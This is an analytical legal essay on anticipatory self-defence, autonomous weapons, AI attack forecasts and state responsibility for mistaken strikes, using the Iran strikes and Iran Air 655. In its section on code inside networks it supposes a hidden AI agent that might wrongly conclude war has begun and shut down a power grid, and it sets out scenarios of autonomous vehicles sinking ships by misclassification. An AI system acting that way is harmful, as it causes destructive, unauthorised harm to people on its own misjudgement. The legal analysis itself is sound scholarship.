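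The *Caroline* case is an odd foundation for a rule about striking first, because international law still allowed states to go to war when Webster was writing, and the rebels were already fighting when the boat burned. Even so, Leys's *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* treats Webster's formula as the modern consensus on what anticipatory self-defence means.

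Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Read literally, those words require an attack that has begun. Supporters of anticipatory self-defence argue that the word "inherent" in the same sentence preserves the older right, including Webster's formula. The International Court of Justice has not chosen between these readings. In Nicaragua's case against the United States, both governments relied on attacks that they said had already happened, so the Court expressed no view on imminent ones. It left the question open again in the Congo's case against Uganda.

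### How close the attack must be

On the strictest view, force is lawful only once an attack has begun. Germany seems to take this view of cyber operations. Its 2021 position paper uses the word "imminent" but denies that a state may strike a prospective attacker who has not yet initiated an attack.

Other governments would act when an attack is about to begin. France has said it could respond to a cyberattack that was about to start "in an imminent and certain manner" if its effects would be serious enough. *The Virginia-Georgetown Manual Concerning the Use of Force Under International Law* (Graham, 2024) sets out rules drawn up by a group of mostly European and North American experts, who found state practice in favour of force against imminent attacks but no agreement on what "imminent" means. Roscini, who considers even this right debatable, would limit it to attacks that are unavoidable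 and so close that there is no time to try anything else.

Under the *last window of opportunity* reading, the attack need not be close in time. Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, proposed this reading more than 20 years ago, arguing that it would be absurd to make a state "take the first hit". In his 2022 version, a state may strike if its adversary can mount an armed attack and has decided to, and if the state would lose its chance of an effective defence by waiting. Britain, the United States and Australia have adopted versions of this. The British and American governments also weigh factors that the lawyer Daniel Bethlehem listed in 2012 for attacks by armed groups, such as how probable the attack is and whether the state could stop it later with less harm to bystanders.

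*Preventive* force targets a danger that may never become an attack. Graham's manual calls it unlawful, and France and Australia also reject it, though they accept some anticipatory self-defence. In 1981 the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor. Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”* (2026) recalls that the United States joined the condemnation and said that one state's capacity to destroy another was not a sufficient basis for defensive force.

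"Pre-emptive" force means force against an imminent attack in the French paper, but force against a non-imminent threat in Graham's manual. An adviser comparing government statements should therefore look at the facts each government had in mind and ignore the adjective.

Kevin Jon Heller makes the main case against the last-window reading in *The “Last Window of Opportunity” Test Is Not the Law* (Opinio Juris, 2025). He counts at most four states that have ever claimed a right to self-defence on this basis. He contrasts them with the 120 members of the Non-Aligned Movement, whose ministers declared in 2019 that Article 51 "is restrictive and should not be re-written or re-interpreted". He also fears that the test makes states more likely to misjudge an adversary's intentions and makes it easier for them to invent pretexts for using force.

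The count is convincing evidence against the last-window reading, but weaker evidence that all 120 states would make a victim wait for the attack to begin. The 2019 declaration condemns a "doctrine of pre-emptive attack" but does not discuss an attack that is minutes away. Heller himself thinks there is a strong case that the strict reading is too restrictive in an age of hypersonic weapons.

Autonomous weapons add to the temptation to act early. In June 2025 Ukraine hid drones in lorries inside Russia and released them close to their target air bases. A government that expects a similar attack may conclude that its last chance to stop it is to bomb the warehouse where the drones are. But a warehouse full of drones looks the same whatever its owner intends, so Heller's worry about mistakes is most serious in such cases.

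### The strikes on Iran

Israel used the last-window argument to justify the attacks it began on 13 June 2025 against Iran's nuclear facilities, its missile programme and people working on nuclear weapons. Danon and Sa’ar (2025), in *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025*, told the Security Council on Israel's behalf that the threat was "existential and imminent" and called the operation "the last window of opportunity to prevent Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons". They also said that Iran had fired hundreds of ballistic missiles at Israel in 2024 and planned to make 10,000 within three years.

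On 22 June 2025 the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. It claimed collective self-defence of Israel in its *Letter dated 27 June 2025* (US Mission to the United Nations, 2025), but did not call the threat imminent. Iran answered, in a letter circulated by the United Nations (2025), that the bombing was aggression under a "false pretence of pre-emptive self-defence".

Schmitt and Tsagourias both used the last-window test to support Israel's case for striking Iran. Heller replied that no state, including Israel, claimed that Iran could yet attack with a nuclear weapon. In 2022, when Schmitt rejected Russia's claim to have pre-empted an attack by Ukraine, he listed actual capability as an essential element. In 2025 he thought it reasonable to extend that element to the likely acquisition of a nuclear weapon in the near term. Heller asks whether the near term is a week, a month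 or a year, and whether a state without bunker-busting bombs may strike earlier than one that has them. This is his best argument, because it shows that a careful scholar loosened the test within three years. Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) also finds the strikes unlawful, because no attack by Iran or its allied groups was under way or imminent.

On 28 February 2026, two days after Iran and the United States had agreed in Geneva to continue nuclear talks, the United States and Israel attacked again and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. This time Washington relied less on imminence. The US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026* (2026) described the war as the "latest stage" of an existing armed conflict and maintained that any analysis of imminence had to consider decades of Iranian conduct. In April the State Department's legal adviser, Reed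 Rubinstein, developed the argument in *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026). According to Just Security, he did not rely on an imminent attack at all.

The same critique explains what is wrong with the argument. The law on conduct during war determines whether an armed conflict exists, and its threshold is so low that capturing one soldier may be enough. Meeting that threshold does not entitle either side to use force without having suffered an armed attack. Russia was already in an armed conflict with Ukraine when it invaded in February 2022, but that did not make the invasion lawful. The argument would be especially dangerous where machines make mistakes. A border drone that shoots two guards in error may start an armed conflict in this sense. On Rubinstein's reasoning, the guards' state could then bomb its neighbour months later without showing that another attack was coming.

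Most international lawyers who commented on the 2026 strikes thought them unlawful, and Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen observed in Just Security that a broad consensus was forming. Even Schmitt, with two colleagues, had concluded before the attack that the justification he had considered in 2025 was no longer available. Opinio Juris' *The Best Available Self-Defense* (2026) adds that Iran's immediate response against Israeli military installations and American forces therefore began as lawful self-defence.

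Governments were more cautious. PassBlue's *UN Security Council Falls Short of Fully Condemning US-Israeli Attack on Iran* (2026) reports that only a handful of states in the Security Council reacted vehemently, among them China, Russia and Pakistan. Pakistan also condemned Iran's attacks on Gulf states. Spain's prime minister rejected the strikes as "unilateral military action", according to Shafaq News' *World powers split over US-Israel strikes, Iran retaliation*. Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026) quotes Britain, France and Germany, which said they had not taken part but did not call the strikes unlawful. Canada and Australia supported the United States in acting to stop Iran from obtaining a nuclear weapon.

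Such responses could loosen the law if other states come to treat them as acceptance. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* (2026) warns that they legitimise the idea that a state may attack because it expects another to develop dangerous weapons, an idea with no obvious limit. Shany and Cohen go further and read the mild reaction as dissatisfaction with the rules themselves. Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (2026) replies that the overwhelming majority of the UN's 193 members still want the ban on force, and that many have made this clear.

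The reply is more persuasive, because a government that keeps quiet out of fear of tariffs, or because it needs American protection against Russia, has not accepted a new legal rule. The American position is also poor evidence for the last-window reading, because the United States said the war had already started and so was not claiming a right to start one.

### When an autonomous attack begins

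Even on the strictest reading of Article 51, a state may respond before an attack causes harm. Under Graham's manual, an armed attack occurs once the attacker starts the specific conduct that will end in the harm, such as launching a missile. Yoram Dinstein, who worked on the manual, called a response at that stage *interceptive* self-defence. He rejected force against a merely conjectural threat, but allowed it once an enemy has "committed itself to an armed attack in an ostensibly irrevocable way".

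Suppose a neighbour's navy has a barge 150 kilometres off the coast carrying 60 loitering munitions whose target profile is electrical substations. At 01:00 the crew switches the munitions on. At 02:00 it launches them, and they fly at 150 kilometres an hour. The crew can call them back by radio until 02:55, when each munition starts to look for its own substation. The first explosion comes at 03:00.

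Activating an autonomous weapon does not by itself start an attack. If it did, every state that sets its air defences to automatic would be continuously attacking its neighbours. A weapon already inside the other state is an exception. The American CAPTOR mine waits on the seabed, classifies the submarines it detects by sound and releases a torpedo at hostile ones. A state that lays such mines in foreign territorial waters does not need to do anything more for them to attack, and on the reasoning of the Nicaragua judgment it has already used force.

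Target selection is too late to count as the start of an attack, even though the definitions of autonomous weapons treat it as the point when the machine does something that a person used to do. If the attack began only then, the defender would have five minutes to stop 60 munitions, and would have to know what was happening inside their software.

Launch is the best choice, although the crew can still recall the swarm for another 55 minutes, unlike a launched missile. A literal reading of "irrevocable" would therefore exclude it, but Dinstein's own example suggests a looser meaning. He argued that the United States could lawfully have sunk the Japanese fleet on its way to Pearl Harbor in 1941, even though that fleet had orders to turn back if talks in Washington succeeded. It is enough that the attacker has visibly set the attack going. The word "ostensibly" also matters, because a defender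 watching radar cannot tell whether a recall link exists.

States launch swarms for exercises, and a government might launch one to frighten a neighbour and then recall it. A launch alone is therefore not enough to justify self-defence, and the defender needs to consider the drones' course, whether they carry warheads, and whether the launching state has announced an exercise or responds when contacted. A swarm that nobody can recall fits Dinstein's test more easily than a crewed bomber, because its launch was the last human decision.

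The table applies the rival readings to the barge, assuming that the defender's information is good and that the strike would be grave enough to be an armed attack.

| What the defender knows | Attack must have begun | Attack must be close in time | Last window of opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The navy has decided to attack within two months, and the barge will soon move to a port that the defender cannot reach | No force | No force | Force may be lawful |
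| The crew has switched the munitions on and has orders to launch in an hour | No force | Force may be lawful | Force may be lawful |
| The swarm is flying towards the coast and the crew can still recall it | Force may be lawful, on Dinstein's approach | Force may be lawful | Force may be lawful |

A radar lock is harder to interpret when it comes from an autonomous system. Dinstein would treat a pilot as already under attack when an enemy missile's radar locks on to the aircraft, because a human enemy who does that normally means to fire. An autonomous patrol drone might point the same radar at everything it meets to classify it. The lock is then weaker evidence of an attack, even though the drone could fire a fraction of a second later.

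An attack can also be close without anyone intending it. In Deeks's scenario, corrupted training data leads State A's underwater vehicles to fire on a cruise ship. Suppose State C had discovered the corruption a day earlier. Under Schmitt's test, C could not lawfully strike, because A had not decided to attack anyone. If Johnston is right that an armed attack needs no intention, C could argue that one was imminent. In practice, C should tell A, which would have good reason to switch the vehicles off.

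### Code already inside a network

Suppose an engineer at an electricity company finds a foreign intelligence service's program in the software that controls the grid, and the program has not yet done anything. Whether an attack has begun or is imminent depends on what would set the program off.

A program set to shut down the grid on a fixed date resembles a time bomb. The attack probably meets Dinstein's test, because the service has committed itself and nobody has to give another order. The Tallinn Manual's experts took a similar view of programs that wait for a particular condition. They compared such programs to mines laid in shipping lanes, and thought an attack was imminent if the condition was likely to occur.

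The experts regarded a program that only gives the service access as a capability, which becomes an imminent attack only once the service has decided to use it. American officials have said the Volt Typhoon intruders were preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a future crisis. Under the experts' approach, their intrusion was serious and probably violated sovereignty, but it was not yet an armed attack.

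An AI agent falls between these cases. The service might instruct it to stay hidden until it concludes that war has broken out, then shut down the grid. As with the timer, no human has to make a further decision. But war may never break out, and the agent may wrongly conclude that it has, perhaps after reading about a naval exercise. The adviser should ask how likely the agent is to act, either because war has broken out or because it wrongly concludes that it has. If the instructions are broad and the agent has already misjudged events elsewhere, the case for treating an attack as imminent is much stronger than the service's intentions would suggest.

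This rarely justifies force, because the company can usually remove the program from its own network. The government needs to argue that an attack is imminent only if it wants to strike the servers or the people behind the program, and it would then have to explain why removing the program was not enough.

### Whether deployment is itself a threat

A standing deployment of autonomous weapons is usually not an unlawful threat of force against a neighbouring state before any of them fires. In its opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice declined to treat possession of them as an unlawful threat in itself. In Nicaragua v. United States, it was not satisfied that American military manoeuvres near Nicaragua's border were an unlawful threat.

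In 2007 an arbitral tribunal found that Suriname had made an unlawful threat when its navy told an oil rig to leave disputed waters or face the consequences. A threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be unlawful, and the same test applies when machines would carry it out. A state that announces its armed unmanned boats will sink any foreign vessel within 40 kilometres of its coast makes an unlawful threat, because part of that zone lies beyond its territorial sea, where foreign ships are free to sail. An announcement that the boats will fire only at vessels that attack them is not an unlawful threat.

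An operator can withdraw a spoken warning in a crisis, but a boat that nobody can contact will carry out its instructions anyway. An announced rule for such a boat is therefore more credible, and its wording matters more. A hidden program in a power grid may be far more dangerous than a publicised patrol boat, but it is hard to call the program a threat when its owner is keeping it secret.

Even an unlawful threat does not by itself entitle the neighbour to use force in self-defence. But the announcement is useful as evidence if the boats later move towards the neighbour's coast.

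### Forecasts as evidence

Armed forces already use AI to look for signs of what an adversary will do. Grimal and Pollard, in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity*, cite a 2021 briefing in which General Glen VanHerck, head of US Northern Command, described using AI to predict behaviour days ahead. No rule prevents a government from relying on such a forecast. How much the forecast proves depends on how good the system is and how often attacks happen.

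This example uses invented figures. A warning system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 days without an attack. The table shows the expected results over 100,000 days.

| How often attacks come | Attacks | Attacks detected | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day in 100,000 | 1 | 0.99 | about 100 | about 1% |
| 1 day in 100 | 1,000 | 990 | 99 | about 91% |

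The system is equally accurate in both rows. In peacetime, a minister who bombed the neighbour at every alarm would be wrong about 99 times out of 100, but in a severe crisis the minister would usually be right. An official who says that the system "is 99% accurate" has therefore not told the minister how likely it is that an attack is coming.

If a second, independent system with the same error rates also gives the alarm, the probability of a real attack rises from 1% to about 91%. But two systems that use the same satellite pictures, or learned from the same past crises, are likely to make the same errors, so the second alarm may add almost nothing.

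The figures for a crisis are also too optimistic. When both sides have put their forces on alert, ordinary movements resemble preparations for an attack, so the false-alarm rate will probably rise. If it rises tenfold, to 1 day in 100, only half of the alarms in the second row would be correct.

The United States has argued that imminence must be judged against decades of Iranian hostility. A record of past attacks suggests that attacks are more frequent, so it rightly makes an alarm more credible, but it does not replace the alarm. A state with a long list of grievances but no sign of a particular attack has shown only that one may come some day. That is the argument used to justify preventive force, not evidence that an attack is imminent.

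Graham's manual requires signs that a "specific and identifiable" attack is imminent. A forecast of "a 70% chance of hostilities this month" does not identify one. Brandis defended Australia's broad approach but still wanted a reasonable and objective basis in all the available evidence. In Oil Platforms, the International Court of Justice called the necessity requirement "strict and objective", so a government cannot satisfy it by saying that it trusted its software. The adviser should ask what the system detected, such as fuel trucks at a launch site or a change in radio traffic, and have people check it by other means. An alarm that nobody can explain is a reason to investigate further and put air defences on alert, but not a reason to strike.

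### The proposal to relax imminence

Grimal and Pollard propose letting *embodied AI*, meaning AI built into a machine that can act, authorise force against grave threats that are not imminent. They admit that this is controversial and that current law does not generally permit it.

One proposal for early self-defence starts from the concern that a state which must wait for losses may be left only with retaliation, which the law forbids. The usual objection to acting early is that force cannot be a last resort while the state still has time for diplomacy. The proposal would avoid this objection by applying the test to the time of the forecast attack. If a machine in 2021 forecasts an attack in 2029, it should calculate every move in between and assess whether force would be necessary in 2029. It should also weigh the aftermath, and act early only if that is likely to cause less harm than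 waiting. The model is a chess engine, whose moves may look pointless to a human champion because it has calculated further ahead.

The concern about harm is reasonable, since destroying ten drones in a shed may well kill fewer people than fighting ten thousand of them later. The rest of the proposal fails. A chess engine works with fixed rules and complete information about the board, while governments hide their forces, bluff and lose elections. Relying on a forecast for 2029 means assuming that no negotiation, treaty or change of government in eight years would remove the threat. The last-resort condition exists to protect those alternatives, which would remain even if better software made the forecast more accurate.

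If a state strikes in 2021 because a machine forecast an attack in 2029, and no attack comes, nobody can tell whether the forecast was wrong or the strike prevented the attack. Under the present rule, an investigator can at least look for the launch order, the fuelled missiles or the drones in the air.

Grimal and Pollard also argue that states already practise a kind of early self-defence when they use propaganda to try to influence one another's populations. Much of their article concerns such campaigns, which they suggest may already be lawful as pre-emptive self-defence. But propaganda is generally not force, so a state does not need the right of self-defence to spread it, and the practice is not evidence of when bombing is lawful. In the most extreme case they consider, where one state incites another's population to armed revolt, the campaign may itself be an unlawful use of force.

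The proposal would also apply to both sides. Suppose two rival states each run a forecasting system that predicts an attack by the other within ten years. If the rule allowed early force, each state would have reason to expect the other to use it, and would therefore report a higher risk. Both could then claim self-defence at the same time, although neither had planned to attack before the forecasts.

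## Letting a machine act in self-defence, and answering for its mistakes

Many governments already let software fire at a missile that will hit a ship in twenty seconds, because no crew could decide and aim in that time, though few would let software start a war over an attack it had forecast for 2029. A system that fires at missiles this way has standing permission to use force in its state's defence. Sooner or later one will fire at something that was not attacking, and the adviser will then be working for the state that fired.

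### Whether a state can give permission in advance

The Charter does not require a person to decide on each act of self-defence. Kleczkowska (2023), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Right to Self-Defence*, therefore sees no legal ground for ruling autonomous weapons out. She divides a weapon's use into development, deployment and operation, and argues that during the first two stages people settle whether its force will be lawful. They write the target descriptions, test the weapon in realistic conditions and choose when to activate it. After that, the weapon only detects things that match those descriptions. A state may therefore use the weapon in self-defence if the state programmed it properly and activated it in the right circumstances.

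She regards systems that intercept incoming missiles, such as Iron Dome or the guns on warships, as indisputably lawful, because they respond to an attack already under way. She thinks a person should authorise any anticipatory strike, because programmers would otherwise have to decide beforehand what counts as imminent, which data prove it and what to hit when no attack has yet happened.

The main objection, which Kleczkowska attributes to Human Rights Watch, is that nobody can decide in advance to use force. Force in self-defence must be necessary and proportionate, and both depend on conditions at the time of the attack. To decide in advance, designers would have to foresee every situation the weapon might face.

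An episode from the Cuban Missile Crisis that Leys retells illustrates the objectors' concern. On 27 October 1962 American warships dropped practice depth charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. Its crew had been out of contact with Moscow for two days, the temperature on board had reached 45°C, and they had authority to use the submarine's nuclear torpedoes. The second-in-command, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to agree to a launch because he did not believe the Americans were attacking. The depth charges would have been enough to trigger a launch by a system programmed to treat explosions near the hull as an attack.

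The objection is much stronger for some targets than for others. When a missile is heading for a ship, there is nobody to negotiate with and shooting it down normally kills no one, so a government can decide on the right response beforehand. Whether to fire on a crewed ship, or on the place a missile came from, depends on things that change by the hour, such as whether the ship has answered the radio. It makes sense to limit standing permission to incoming weapons and to require a person's approval for anything with people aboard.

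Even that limit works only if the system can tell the two apart. Kleczkowska's "indisputable" cases are lawful when the object on the radar really is a missile.

### Iran Air flight 655

The best-known mistake of this kind happened in the Persian Gulf in July 1988 and involved a computerised air-defence system with people still in charge of it. The last of the American strikes at issue in the Oil Platforms case had taken place less than three months earlier. The year before, an Iraqi aircraft had hit the American warship *Stark* with two missiles, killing 37 of its crew. In the month before the incident, Iran moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, a shared civil and military airport, and American forces expected an Iranian attack around the 4 July weekend. These details come from the American pleading in the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988*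 (2000), which gives the American side.

On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired at a helicopter belonging to the American cruiser *Vincennes*. The cruiser and a second American warship closed in, and at about 06:43 UTC they opened fire on the boats. One of the *Vincennes*'s two guns then failed, and the captain turned the ship sharply at 30 knots to aim the other at the boats. The turn made the ship lean 30 degrees, and books and loose equipment fell off the desks in the room where the crew tracked aircraft.

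Four minutes after the shooting began, Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late. The *Vincennes* detected it at 47 nautical miles. The ship's Aegis system, which linked its radar, displays and missiles, showed the aircraft as a symbol with a line indicating its speed and direction, and gave the exact figures on a separate readout. Aegis could not determine the type of aircraft, so the crew had to work that out, and they labelled it "unknown--assumed enemy".

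They had several reasons. The aircraft had left an airfield that fighters used and was flying towards the ship. They believed they had picked up an identification signal typical of military aircraft, and did not detect the weather radar they expected from an airliner. American ships broadcast seven warnings on a military distress frequency and four on the civil one, and nobody answered. The captain decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after first learning of the aircraft. Two missiles destroyed the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

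The pleading concedes that the ship was also receiving information that did not fit an attacking aircraft. The US Defense Department's own inquiry found that the ship's recorded data showed the airliner climbing normally and transmitting a civilian code, while crew members were telling the captain that it was descending. Leys describes the crew as relying on Aegis's reports, but on the most important point Aegis's measurements were correct and people misread them.

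A fully automatic system would not necessarily have spared the airliner. It might have done so if it was programmed to give most weight to the altitude and the civilian code, but a system programmed to fire at any aircraft that left a military airfield, kept approaching and ignored warnings would also have fired, and sooner.

Some of the causes existed long before the four minutes. American warships could usually talk to civil aircraft only on the distress frequency, so they could not follow conversations with air traffic control. The *Vincennes* had the airline timetable, but the flight was late. Investigators from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, found that nobody could have identified the aircraft positively without its flight plan and progress reports. The Iranian military did not use its "red alert" procedure to warn air traffic control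 of the battle beneath a civil route.

### The arguments and the settlement

The United States said it had acted in self-defence. Iranian boats were attacking its ships, and the captain feared an imminent attack from the air. According to RMLNLU Law Review's *The Downing of Flight PS752* (2021), the Defense Department concluded that the crew had made an honest and reasonable mistake and had not been negligent. ICAO's investigators did not say whether the mistake was honest or reasonable.

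Iran sued the United States in May 1989 under two aviation treaties, and later added the friendship treaty that it also used in the Oil Platforms case. In its 1992 reply, Iran said that the United States had shot down an unarmed airliner in Iranian airspace as part of a policy of helping Iraq. It also said that the *Vincennes* had entered Iranian waters to commit aggression. The United States admitted that the ship was in waters Iran claimed when it fired, but said that this had been necessary for self-defence against the gunboats. The misidentification of the airliner was central to the United States' case, but Iran argued that it was no defence.

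Other governments did not accept Iran's case. The Security Council expressed deep distress but did not condemn the United States, and ICAO's Council treated the loss as an accident caused by misidentification. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic finds that Britain, France, Italy, Germany, Japan, Argentina and Brazil seemed to share the American view that a state might not be responsible if it acted on a mistaken belief that it was under attack.

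The Court never ruled on the dispute. The United States had offered money to the victims' families from the start, and many accepted, but the United States said that Iran had stopped its nationals from accepting. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the Iranian dead, without accepting legal liability. The International Court of Justice's summary of *Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988* records that the two governments dropped the case on 22 February 1996 after a "full and final settlement". Papp (2016) found that the Court had still never decided the merits of a case about the shooting down of an aircraft.

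The episode is therefore the best evidence that states tolerate mistaken self-defence, but it is weak. Several of the sympathetic governments were close American allies, and the United States had already promised to pay. Its ships were also already fighting. If the gunboats had begun an armed attack, the United States already had a right to use force and was mistaken about a target. When a machine wrongly detects an attack in peacetime, the mistake is about whether its state has any right to use force at all, and it is much less clear that governments would forgive that.

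### Three standards for a mistaken belief

The Articles on State Responsibility do not list mistake as an excuse, and Article 21 covers only "lawful" self-defence. A state that fired in error therefore has to argue that Article 51 of the UN Charter protects reasonable mistakes. Lawyers have offered three answers to whether it does.

Under *strict liability*, a state that uses force in self-defence when there was no attack is responsible, however careful it was. This fits the Charter's words "if an armed attack occurs". Leys supports strict liability, arguing that force cannot be necessary to answer an attack that never happened. He relies on David Linnan, who found little support for mistaken self-defence in cases or scholarship. RMLNLU Law Review also favours strict liability, and cites the inquiry that held Russia responsible for the Dogger Bank incident of 1904, when a Russian fleet on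 its way to fight Japan fired on British fishing boats in the North Sea, taking them for Japanese torpedo boats. The international commission of inquiry found that there had been no torpedo boats and that opening fire was not justified. This gives some support to strict liability, but the commission may simply have thought the admiral's belief unreasonable, and it was writing forty years before the Charter.

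The second answer, from Milanovic, tentatively suggests a "limited, honest and objectively reasonable form of mistake of fact" for on-the-spot reactions, where the need to act meets Webster's formula from the *Caroline* correspondence, leaving no moment for deliberation. A pilot with seconds to respond to a radar lock could rely on it, but a cabinet that orders a bombing after a week of study could not.

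The Tallinn Manual would go further. A state may act if it reasonably determines that an armed attack has occurred or is about to, and others must judge that determination on the information available at the time. This rule is not limited to decisions made on the spot. For example, if forged documents convinced a government over several days that its neighbour was about to attack, and the government bombed an airfield there, it would be responsible under strict liability and could not use Milanovic's exception. It might escape responsibility under the Tallinn rule if the forgery would have fooled any reasonable government.

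Strict liability is fairer to the victims, who had done nothing wrong and whose state should not have to prove carelessness. But under it, a government cannot know when it acts whether it is acting lawfully. The Tallinn rule makes that possible, but a state could benefit from its own ignorance unless "available" includes what a reasonable state would have gathered. Milanovic's version seems the best of the three for human decisions, because it protects only people who had no time to check.

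Whichever standard applies, a reasonable mistake should not take away the victim's right of self-defence. If the *Vincennes* had fired by mistake at a frigate, the frigate's crew could hardly have had a duty to let the missiles hit. The sensible reading, which no court has confirmed, is that the mistake relieves the state that fired of responsibility but still allows the victim to defend itself.

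### Two warships and a faulty fleet

Ashley Deeks, who devised the poisoned underwater vehicles, has adapted these standards to AI. She would require a state to act in good faith and in an objectively reasonable way. Software has no good faith, so the test applies to the people who built, tested and deployed it. A reasonable state, in her view, would:

- train the system on enough data of good quality
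- test it during development and again in realistic conditions, remembering that it may meet other states' autonomous systems
- make sure that it uses only necessary and proportionate force
- carry out the legal review that the law on conduct during war requires for new weapons

Before deployment, she also wants the state to demand very high confidence in the system's performance, pay friendly hackers to attack it, and test it against an opposing AI system run in-house or by an ally. She thinks a reasonable state would do these things anyway. If other governments disagree, she would have them adopt a higher standard, an "abundance of caution", like the precautionary rules some states apply to poorly understood hazards. An adviser needs to know which standard requires a check, because a state that skips one required by reasonableness may have broken existing law, while the higher standard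 would not bind states until they accept it.

Her first scenario uses the same kind of fleet as the poisoned one, but without the sabotage. State A's vehicles have passed the navy's standard tests, including some in realistic conditions. Two warships from State B cross A's territorial sea in *innocent passage*, the right of foreign ships to pass through coastal waters if they do not threaten the coastal state. The vehicles malfunction, classify the passage as an imminent attack and sink both ships.

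| What State A did before deployment | Strict liability | Good faith and reasonableness, ordinary checks | With the extra checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used too little data or misread its test results | Responsible | Responsible | Responsible |
| Passed its standard tests with no sign of the fault | Responsible | Possibly not responsible | Probably responsible |
| Also passed the extra checks with no sign of the fault | Responsible | Probably not responsible | Probably not responsible |

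Deeks requires A to show that its error was honest and reasonable, and notes that even then it may have to pay for the ships. This may be hard to show, because A's own engineers may be unable to establish why the vehicles fired. Kleczkowska would excuse a state only for "a fatal mistake" or an unforeseen collapse of the system that supplies the weapon's data. She does not define a fatal mistake, and if any lethal malfunction counted, A would be responsible for almost nothing.

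Under the stricter standard, Deeks thinks A would be unlikely to escape responsibility, because robust testing should have prevented the error. That inference is a little quick; if every error proves that the testing was inadequate, the standard amounts to strict liability. Passing 300 realistic trials without a mistake shows, with 95% confidence, only that a system errs less than about once in 100 encounters. If 200 foreign warships cross A's waters in a year, that is compatible with two wrongful attacks a year. To show an error rate below 1 in 10,000, or about one wrongful attack in fifty years, A would need some 30,000 trials without a mistake. Only simulation could supply that many, and it would miss situations the programmers had not thought to simulate.

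Requiring human approval is easier. A warship at 15 knots takes 48 minutes to cross the 12 nautical miles of a territorial sea, which is long enough for an officer to check the data and radio the ship. A vehicle that cannot reach an officer can hold its fire unless a weapon is actually coming at it. A had that option, and its failure to take it is the best argument that the deployment was unreasonable, whatever the tests showed. Milanovic's exception does not cover A for the same reason. The exception is for people who have no time to deliberate, but A had months and chose a weapon that would act without using the time available.

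### Whose belief, and when

The mistake-of-fact tests assume that one person held a belief at one moment. At the time of the sinking, nobody in State A believed anything about B's ships. Officials had formed the belief that the fleet was safe to deploy, but they did so long before the ships arrived.

A should have to satisfy two conditions to claim self-defence. It must have been reasonable to deploy the system with those powers in those waters, and a trained officer with the same sensor data must have been able to conclude reasonably that an attack was imminent. The first condition lets the adviser take account of carelessness in the laboratory. Without the second, A could win with a good test report even if the sonar plainly showed two ships sailing quietly past, and a state could improve its legal position by removing the officer.

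A machine may detect a pattern too faint for any officer to notice. The state should then have to show that the pattern had reliably predicted attacks in real use, because acting on an unexplained output does not make it more convincing.

Leys rightly notes that investigators can question a soldier about what she saw but cannot get a comparable account from a complex AI system, and he thinks this will push the law towards a wholly objective test. An objective test could require either that there really was an attack or only that the data would have convinced a reasonable observer of one. Investigators can check the second from recorded data, without any account from the machine. His argument is therefore a good reason to drop honesty from the test for machines, but it does not establish strict liability.

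Errors made long before a weapon is fired also matter when a person, rather than a machine, fires it. In January 2020, hours after Iran had fired missiles at bases housing American troops in Iraq, one of its air-defence crews shot down a Ukrainian airliner leaving Tehran, killing 176 people. *Mistakes of Fact in Use of Force Against Civilian Aircraft* (Regojo Montero, 2022) examines the case. Iran's investigators reported that the crew had moved their unit and not realigned its radar, so the aircraft's apparent direction was off by more than 100 degrees. An operator looking at that screen may have sincerely believed the aircraft was a threat. Judging only the last few seconds would leave out both the misaligned radar and the decision to keep the airspace open that night.

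Oona Hathaway makes a related point about the law on conduct during war. In *'Mistakes' in War* (2024), a lecture on civilian casualties caused by the American military, she argues that the military could have foreseen and prevented some errors if it had learned more from earlier ones. The problem is worse with a fleet of identical machines, because every unit has the same fault, but the remedy is simpler, because a state can withdraw or correct them all at once. Deeks says a reasonable state would deactivate the vehicles after the first error and test them again. If A leaves them at sea and they sink a third ship, A will struggle to argue that the mistake was reasonable.

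A reasonable state should also expect different things as the technology spreads. In another of Deeks's scenarios, state A's underwater vehicles approach state B's and use sonar to study them. B's vehicles respond to sonar by jamming it. A's vehicles treat jamming as hostile and fire warning shots. B's vehicles are built to defend themselves against anything that shoots in their direction, so they sink A's. Each programme might look defensible on its own, although Deeks doubts that jamming is threatening enough to justify warning shots. She suggests that in 2015 such an encounter might have been rare enough for both states to plead force majeure. Now that such vehicles are common, she thinks both states acted unreasonably in failing to foresee it.

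An adviser can do most to protect the government before it switches a system on. The file should record who approved the deployment, what error rate the tests supported, which situations nobody tested, and why a person could not approve each shot. The system should also send its sensor data to a recorder that survives the engagement. Leys gives the example of a drone that dives into the radar it has identified as hostile and destroys the only evidence that it was right. The state would then have no evidence of the armed attack it has to prove.

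## Deciding whether force is a necessary and proportionate reply

Suppose other governments accept that the neighbour's drone destroyed the radar station, and that losing the station and four technicians was grave enough to be an armed attack. An armed attack still gives a state no automatic right to reply with force, as O'Meara explains in *Exploring the Necessity and Proportionality of Self-Defense in the Cyber Context* (2025). Customary law adds conditions that Article 51 does not mention.

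*Necessity* means that the state has no reasonable alternative to force. It need not try alternatives that it could reasonably expect to fail. *Proportionality* limits the force to what the defence requires. *Immediacy* means that the state acts within a reasonable time after the attack, whereas imminence concerns attacks that have not started. Roscini treats immediacy as evidence of necessity, because a government that waits a year before replying probably did not need force to protect itself. There is no fixed deadline, and a state may take time to identify the attacker, move its forces or try diplomacy.

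### Defence and reprisal

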